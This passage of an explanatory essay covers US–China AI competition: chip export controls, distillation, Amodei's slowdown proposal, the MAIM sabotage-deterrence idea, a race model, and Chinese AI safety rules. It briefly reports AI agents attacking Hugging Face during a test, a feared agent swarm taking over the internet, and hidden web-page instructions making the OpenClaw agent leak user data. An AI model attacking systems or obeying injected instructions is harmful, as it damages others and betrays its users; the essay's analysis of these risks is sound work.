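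"Competition" poorly describes the adoption of AI, because a Chinese factory that uses AI to find faulty parts does not stop an American hospital from using it to read scans. China's AI Plus policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is mostly about this kind of use. It calls for AI in industry, science, health care and government. It sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but no date for building the world's most capable model.

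The two governments differ in emphasis. Washington's 2025 plan also promotes adoption and exports, and some Chinese companies want to build the most advanced AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It is also hard to tell how far Beijing prefers cheap, widely used AI and how far it is settling for it because it has fewer chips.

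### How chip controls work

A company that wants to sell a restricted chip to China needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, but American rules still cover them because the factories use American software and machines.

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

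The US export rules of October 2022 restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which was as fast as its restricted A100 but had slower connections to other chips. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test, so Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20. The 2022 rules also restricted sales of machines for making advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan later added their own limits.

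| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Allowed until April 2025, and under licence from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Possible under licence since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Not allowed |

American policy on chip exports changed repeatedly in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip sales across much of the world, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Trump's officials stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in April and allowed them again in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

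In December Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20. This followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Since January 2026 BIS has considered applications case by case, and the government collects a 25% tariff as the chips pass through the US. The H200 and a similar chip from Nvidia's rival AMD are the most advanced chips China may buy.

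### The rule of November 16, 2026

Controls on shipping chips did not stop Chinese companies from renting them. A developer in Beijing could train a model over the internet on restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre without the chips entering China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule against this on November 16, and it took effect three days later.

Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200 chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the rule by spreading its rented chips over several sites. Data centres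 already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are largely exempt. Factories that make chips for other companies must presume that an advanced chip is restricted, and the rule gives some of them fewer ways to show otherwise. It also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting the trained parameters of advanced models.

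A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, strongly influenced the timing. Investigators suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. On November 23, the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List.

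BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, therefore leads both the AI talks with China and a department that helped produce the newest restrictions on it.

### Have the controls slowed China?

The controls have probably slowed China, but by less than the gap in computing power suggests. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones, though nobody can observe how good they would be without the controls. American companies would have bought more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls, because they have more money.

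Smuggling has weakened the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. This is one firm's estimate of a secret trade, so it could be far off.

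Companies have shipped few of the AI chips that the US has licensed for sale to China. They asked to ship over 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31% of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as companies that support China's military. In July, an official told Congress that "very few" chips had been shipped. Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 each.

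Chinese companies may still not have enough chips, because Beijing has held back imports to make them buy Chinese ones. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that companies must keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. By late 2026, Beijing was at least as big an obstacle to Chinese companies getting H200s as Washington was.

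Future controls could matter more. Rhodium Group compared a looser American policy, which would let Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies, with strict enforcement and no H200 licences. Under the strict policy, the American lead in computing power doubles to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the lead depends heavily on how many chips China can make itself.

| American lead in computing power in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
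| --- | --- | --- |
| Looser policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict policy | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the US lead in both columns. But if the controls themselves push China from slow to fast growth, the US ends up with the same fivefold lead it would have had under a looser policy. Huang makes a version of this argument when he says controls speed up China's self-reliance. The main reply is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced self-sufficiency targets the next year. The controls have surely given Chinese companies more reason to buy Chinese chips, but the state would have pushed them that way anyway.

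Rhodium Group expects the US to end up somewhere between the two policies, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many hard questions, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. Answers that show the reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train an Alibaba model further, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

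Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, helps a company short of chips because it can pay for a difficult answer once and use it repeatedly. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes companies that sent requests through networks of intermediaries to hide the requests' origin, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation "the core—not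 merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day, but most of its reply defended distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance. Neither reply addressed the alleged use of intermediaries. The comparison with American companies is also weaker than it sounds, because Chinese developers publish their open models for others to build on, while the American companies try to prevent the use they complain about.

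Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation seems to have involved too little data to replace ordinary training. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) since late 2024. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion would be less than 0.1% of that. But the amount of data is a poor guide to its value, since a worked solution to a hard problem can teach a model more than thousands of ordinary web pages.

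Distillation therefore likely explains a good part of the narrowing, especially in reasoning and coding, but probably not most of it, because a Chinese company still needs a strong model of its own before a few thousand examples can improve it much. The next year may give a better test. If American companies block distillation and the gap hardly changes, the official who called distillation the main reason for the narrowing was wrong. CNBC has reported that limits on both chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

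### Self-reliance, rare earths and open models

Beijing wants to rely as little as possible on American technology. It has told companies to avoid some Nvidia chips and has barred foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state money. Huawei is the leading Chinese supplier. James writes that Chinese-made chips now "corner" the home market, but this is partly because both governments keep Nvidia's chips out.

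Huawei's chips are still slower than Nvidia's. According to Huawei's plans from September 2025, its first new AI chip of 2026 would do about one quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, roughly half the speed of the H200, which Nvidia announced in 2023. Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips together, which uses more electricity. Output is also limited because Chinese factories cannot buy the Dutch machines used to make the most advanced chips. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao accept that tighter controls could partly limit China's access to advanced computing power. They also expect demand for affordable AI services to speed up the move to Chinese chips.

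Rare earths are China's best means of retaliation. These metals are used in the strong magnets inside electric cars, missiles and many industrial machines, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign car factories soon had to stop work. That October it announced much wider rules, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of those used for advanced chips. It suspended the wider rules for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and Washington suspended an expansion of its blacklist in return. Trump's remark about avoiding a "blow up" suggests that fear of retaliation still restrains American officials.

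Open-weight models are a gentler means of competing. A company in Kenya or Brazil can download a Chinese model, adapt it to its own language and run it without paying the developer or sending data to China. Publishing models also suits a developer that lacks chips, because users run them on their own. The Chinese government encourages publication and presents it as sharing the benefits of AI, in contrast to what it calls an American monopoly. But much of the developers' motive is commercial, since many foreign companies would not trust a service hosted in China.

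Open models give China less power over other countries than chips give the US. The US can refuse the next shipment of chips, but a Chinese developer can only stop publishing new models and cannot take back the ones people have already downloaded. Countries that adopt Chinese models can also run them on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre, so China can win users for its models while the US still sells the hardware.

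## Would a democratic lead make AI safer or more dangerous?

An American lead could make AI safer by giving companies time to test and fix their systems before Chinese rivals catch up. It could also make AI more dangerous if China responds by cutting its own testing short or by trying to sabotage the leader. The effect depends on the size of the lead, how the US gets it, and whether anyone uses the extra time for safety work.

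### The case for a lead

Dictators depend on soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could remove this limit on dictators' power. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

A government that controlled such a system could send armed drones to follow every citizen. It could read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with it, including those who have never said so. It could use AI companions to shape people's opinions over years, and use the AI to plan its strategy. Anyone who wanted to overthrow it would have no soldiers to win over and nowhere to organise, so the dictatorship might be permanent.

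Amodei also fears that such a dictatorship could rule other countries, because recursive self-improvement might make its lead in AI impossible to overcome. He worries most about China because it combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

He considers several objections. Nuclear weapons might deter a conqueror, but he thinks powerful AI might find hidden submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. Other countries could build defences, but only if they had comparable AI. Even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the rest, each could still crush its own people.

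A democratic lead is also supposed to make AI safer. If the US denied China chips for a few years, democracies would gain a "buffer" they could use to build AI more carefully. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* similarly warns that both sides in a tight race would abandon caution for fear of the other getting there first. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies already have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

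Another argument is that AI reflects the society that builds it. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) told Congress that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism". Chinese law requires chatbots to avoid forbidden subjects, but "inescapably" is too strong for open-weight models, because foreign users can retrain them.

Preventing permanent dictatorship inside China is a weak reason for an American lead, since the Chinese government can use slightly older models on its own people. An American lead would help people in China only if the US used it to change how their government behaves. Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses. He also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Chinese leaders would probably see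 that as a plan to overthrow them.

### Can a lead in models become lasting domination?

The fear that China could dominate other countries is a better reason for wanting a lead, but the argument depends on several steps that Amodei mostly asserts. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Even with a better model, a country that wants a drone army still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment to the battlefield.

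This objection is less reassuring if China leads than if the US does. Chinese companies already make most of the world's small commercial drones, and China has far more factory robots than the US. If China also had the best models, it would be well placed to turn them into weapons.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the argument for racing assumes AI can provide a "decisive strategic advantage", a term Nick Bostrom coined in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage large enough for world domination. The US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 gives some reason to doubt this, since it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. But Amodei's argument depends on AI helping to design better AI, and nuclear bombs did not help to design better bombs.

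So far, Chinese companies have stayed only months behind American ones. They can learn from published research, distil American models and hire experienced engineers. This is good evidence about the past few years but weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most AI research. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was starting to happen across the industry and that progress had been drastically faster since roughly the summer.

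Lasting domination also requires an AI that obeys its owner. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. Amodei partly answers this by saying that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and could dominate democracies if they kept it. Both outcomes would be bad for the US. But democracy would also gain nothing if an American company won the race with an AI it could not control.

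A few months' lead in today's models would not let either country dominate the other. A similar lead could matter much more if AI research became largely automated, and nobody knows how likely that is. Amodei's case is therefore best understood as an argument for a precaution against a disaster that may never happen. The precaution's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits, especially if it makes a different disaster more likely.

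### How much time would it buy?

In January Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he wanted American companies to slow down. Puel (2026) noted this change of position in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*. The reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

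Under his plan, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would check that they do. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Until China agrees, the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over China, according to a passage quoted in Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). If they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. For example, if an American company would finish a dangerous model in January and a Chinese company would match it in June, the American company could spend about five months on safety before losing its lead.

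But Amodei says that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. A lead of three to six months is too short to provide that much time. American companies may have a longer lead in models they have not released, but it is probably still too short. The plan therefore needs tighter chip controls to slow China down, an agreement with China, or both.

Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so they might slow down if American companies did. *America First* suggests, as speculation, that US companies could therefore pace themselves without losing their lead. If that is right, a five-month lead could allow more than five months of caution.

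A lead over China also does little to reduce competition between American companies. Anthropic's closest rival is usually OpenAI or Google, which might release a better model next week. Amodei recognises this and says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Without such coordination, a company that slows down may just lose its place to another American company.

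The companies may not use the time well, either. Amodei wrote that US companies were "carefully preventing" the risk of losing control. Shultz calls this untrue, and the attack on Hugging Face supports him. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

In *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, Toda accepts Amodei's view of the danger and argues that coordination among democracies cannot be enough. Amodei seems reluctant to go much further without China. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that in December 2026 Amodei said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

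### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another and provoke a response. Suppose Washington blocks chip sales to China solely to gain time for testing. Officials in Beijing see a rival holding back their economy and army while building what may be a decisive weapon. They cannot be sure of Washington's motives, so they spend more on chips and AI. American officials then treat this spending as proof that China is racing, and both sides have less time for safety.

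*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei's January essay for ignoring this problem. It also argues that he confuses autocratic governments, which repress their own people, with aggressive ones, which threaten other countries. The distinction is useful, but China fits both descriptions, because it also threatens to take Taiwan by force. China, in turn, has reasons to fear an American lead. Shultz notes that the US military has already used AI in its war with Iran, with Anthropic's help.

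Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has argued that talk of an AI race is itself dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned that such talk could create fear and discourage cooperation even if nobody was racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that American claims about a Chinese race to build superhuman AI went well beyond the evidence and could help cause the race they described.

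Similarly, during the Cold War, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the US was far ahead. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument still fits the Chinese state fairly well, since its AI Plus policy is mostly about adoption, but it fits ambitious Chinese developers such as DeepSeek less well.

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while advocating restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down.

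Xiang's description is accurate, but the plan is not contradictory, since governments often pressure a rival before negotiating. Still, the pressure gives China a reason to doubt that safety is the real purpose. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), Qi reported that Chinese experts believe both sides of the American debate want to contain China. They have a point, since Trump opposes a slowdown in order to stay ahead and Amodei supports one only as far as the US can stay ahead.

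Softer language might help a little. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. The study was about public opinion, so it is weaker evidence of how leaders decide. *On the adolescence of technology*, a response to the January essay, supports export controls but opposes an "aggressively adversarial framing". A government can block chip sales without calling the buyer a danger to the world. But Beijing has objected to American chip controls since 2022, and would probably still object if Washington explained them more politely.

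### Deterrence by sabotage

If Chinese leaders thought an American lead was about to become permanent, they might attack before it did. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which the research group FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes turning this danger into a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission that said the US must win the AI competition. The paper warns against trying to win it outright with a secret government project, because China would notice and respond.

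The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and that could give one country dominance. A government might start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. If every government expected its own bid for dominance to fail in this way, none would have much reason to make one.

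Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already roughly in this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to keep the situation stable by saying in advance what they would attack and building data centres away from cities. They also want to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned whether MAIM would work as nuclear deterrence does. A government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack and can retaliate, but under MAIM it has to strike first, during peacetime, at a project that may be harmless.

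In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments may not be able to see how close a rival is to superintelligence. They could miss a real breakthrough, or attack in response to one that had not happened. A new algorithm might bring a project much closer without any change visible to satellites.

A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centre is also hard to believe. Secret sabotage is more believable, but it may delay a project by only a few weeks, and the victim can restore a stolen or damaged model from a copy. The best defence of MAIM is that a government may become more cautious if it merely suspects that its rival can keep interfering, even if the interference never stops a project for good.

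If MAIM does describe how the powers would behave, China might tolerate being six months behind, but an American project that looked set to give the US lasting dominance would be the most likely to provoke an attack.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show how one team's lead and hostility between teams affect safety. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

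A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a safe win by its rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by a gap of d. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

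- It can let the leader win. There is a chance s that the AI is safe, so this is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- It can overtake. To make up the gap, it has to choose a safety level just below s − d, so this is worth almost s − d.

The follower will stay behind as long as the first option is worth at least as much as the second:

s(1 − e) ≥ s − d

s − se ≥ s − d

se ≤ d

s ≤ d/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e without risking its lead. Safety is a probability, so it cannot go above 1 even when the gap is larger than the enmity.

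With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.25 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. At 0.25, the follower gets 0.05 whether it stays behind or overtakes. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower would overtake, because it would get almost 0.3 by doing so and only 0.1 by staying behind.

| Gap (d) | Enmity (e) | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
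| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

In these numbers, which are only illustrations, doubling the gap lowers the chance of disaster exactly as much as halving the enmity. Widening the gap therefore makes AI safer only if the gap grows by a larger proportion than the enmity. Suppose the US starts with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, then widens the gap to 0.3 with measures that double the enmity to 0.8. Its lead has grown by half, but the chance of disaster has risen from 50% to 62.5%.

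If the US leads and China follows, Beijing's fear of an American win, rather than Washington's fear of a Chinese one, limits how safely the US develops AI. A promise that an American win would not threaten the Chinese government could make AI safer, if Beijing believed it. Talk of weakening autocracies from the inside makes AI less safe.

The model leaves out theft, sabotage and agreements between teams. It also assumes that teams race only once and that safety always slows them down, although a more reliable AI may also be more useful. In reality there are more than two competitors, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can increase the danger. They found that the danger can also increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close has a stronger reason to cut back on safety.

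Perhaps the most important assumption is that both teams understand the risk. A leading team that thinks a disaster is impossible has no reason to give up any of its lead to work on safety.

### "China will win" in American politics

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the fears about AI "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said. He also told reporters that the US was leading China in AI and that he wanted "to keep it ..." (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On social media, he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

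Other Republicans used China to argue against a slowdown. Qi reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the US lose its competitive edge, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent had said a week earlier that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, but he added that AI companies should be accountable for what they build, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

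Trump later softened his tone. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

People have used the same argument against much smaller measures than a slowdown. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies could not train on copyrighted works. That December, Trump cited a race with America's adversaries when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He has also invoked China against people who want to limit data centre construction, many of whom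 worry about noise and electricity bills.

Most safety rules would barely reduce the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, and starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. A 2% reduction would leave a 9.8-fold advantage, or about 5.9-fold using Rhodium Group's newer estimate of a sixfold advantage. These figures are rough, but the true effect would have to be many times larger for such rules to cause the US to lose the race.

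If the lead is only three to six months, however, a real slowdown of three months could use up half or all of it, so critics of Amodei's plan are right to ask what China would do in the meantime.

However, the administration has not treated the race as an overriding concern. It licensed large sales of AI chips to Chinese customers before it tightened the rules in November. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Officials were also evidently willing to hold back an American company when they believed the danger was real. In June they forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks because they feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

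Some opponents of the slowdown instead questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. He said companies worried about their own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) also described the calls as a bid for market dominance, and noted that the same companies were still buying computing power and preparing to go public.

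The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic was ahead and would benefit from rules that kept it there. But Sacks's advice does not solve the problem the race creates, which is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. That is why Amodei asked for rules that would apply to all of them.

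## What does the Chinese state mean by AI safety?

Chinese officials use the term "AI safety" both for keeping AI under human control and for stopping it from undermining the Communist Party. The binding rules deal mostly with the content AI services provide to the public. Official concern about weapons and loss of control has grown quickly since 2024, but it appears mainly in guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow.

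### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Food safety, cybersecurity and national security are all kinds of *anquan*, so translators have to judge which English word fits. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses both, writing "Safety/Security" in its translation of a state research institute's report.

The Chinese state treats a chatbot's political opinions as a safety problem because of Party doctrine. In 2014 Xi Jinping introduced a "holistic" view of national security, which covers everything from the armed forces to the food supply. Its foundation is political security, meaning the Party's hold on power. A chatbot that criticises the Party therefore threatens anquan, the Chinese word for both safety and security, and so does a model that escapes its operators' control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial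 Intelligence Laboratory combined the two concerns in a commentary for the internet regulator's website, writing that official guidance on AI should protect "national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity", China Daily reported.

Both meanings can apply to one product. In March 2026, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw, a popular AI agent with a lobster mascot, leak its users' data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" and warned that the agent could spread misinformation, according to *AI Safety in China #26* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety.

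English-speaking governments have to choose between "safety" and "security". In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and a few months later the US dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. Chinese officials use one word for both and never have to say which meaning comes first, so their rules are a better guide to their priorities than their vocabulary.

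### What must a company file and test?

China has regulated AI piece by piece. It has no general AI law, though Chinese experts had written drafts of one by October 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

| In force since | What the rules cover | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | File details of the algorithm and a self-assessment |
| January 2023 | AI-made or AI-altered media | Verify users' identities and label realistic fakes |
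| August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator |
| September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data |
| November 2025 | Testing of generative AI services | Check training data and test the model's answers |
| January 2026 | Cybersecurity, with a new clause on AI | No specific duty, but the state commits itself to monitoring AI risks |

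The filing duty applies to services that could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization", as *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the first filings in August 2022, from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Companies must update their filings when they change their systems, and a major change can lead to a new security review.

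A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to do roughly the following:

1. It checks its training data. Under technical requirements from 2024, it cannot use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and updates them every month.
3. It puts a sample of the questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable.
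4. It files the results with the regulator, whose officials may also question the model, and waits for approval.

The first group of risks on the list covers violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, threats to national unity, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers. None of the 31 risks is about a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control.

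China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. The questions test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and public artwork as a possible form of "terrorism and extremism".

The 2024 requirements include a set of questions that a model must refuse at least 95% of the time and another that it may refuse at most 5% of the time. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so to pass, a company's model has to give acceptable answers to them rather than refuse every political question.

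The effects reach foreign users too. When China Media Project asked three Chinese models in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) models recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also praised the government.

Some of the other rules would be uncontroversial in a democracy. Labels help people recognise fakes, though the hidden label also helps the state trace who made a file. In 2026 the authorities banned virtual romantic partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Under a recent opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a chatbot is liable for harm only if it was at fault, but developers must take more care as their systems become more autonomous (Yablonskaya, *China AI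 Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, 2026).

For frontier risks, the biggest gap in the 2023 rules is that they cover only services offered to the public. A company can train a very powerful model and use it for its own research without filing anything. Some of the worst failures may occur outside public services, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

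### Growing concern about frontier risks

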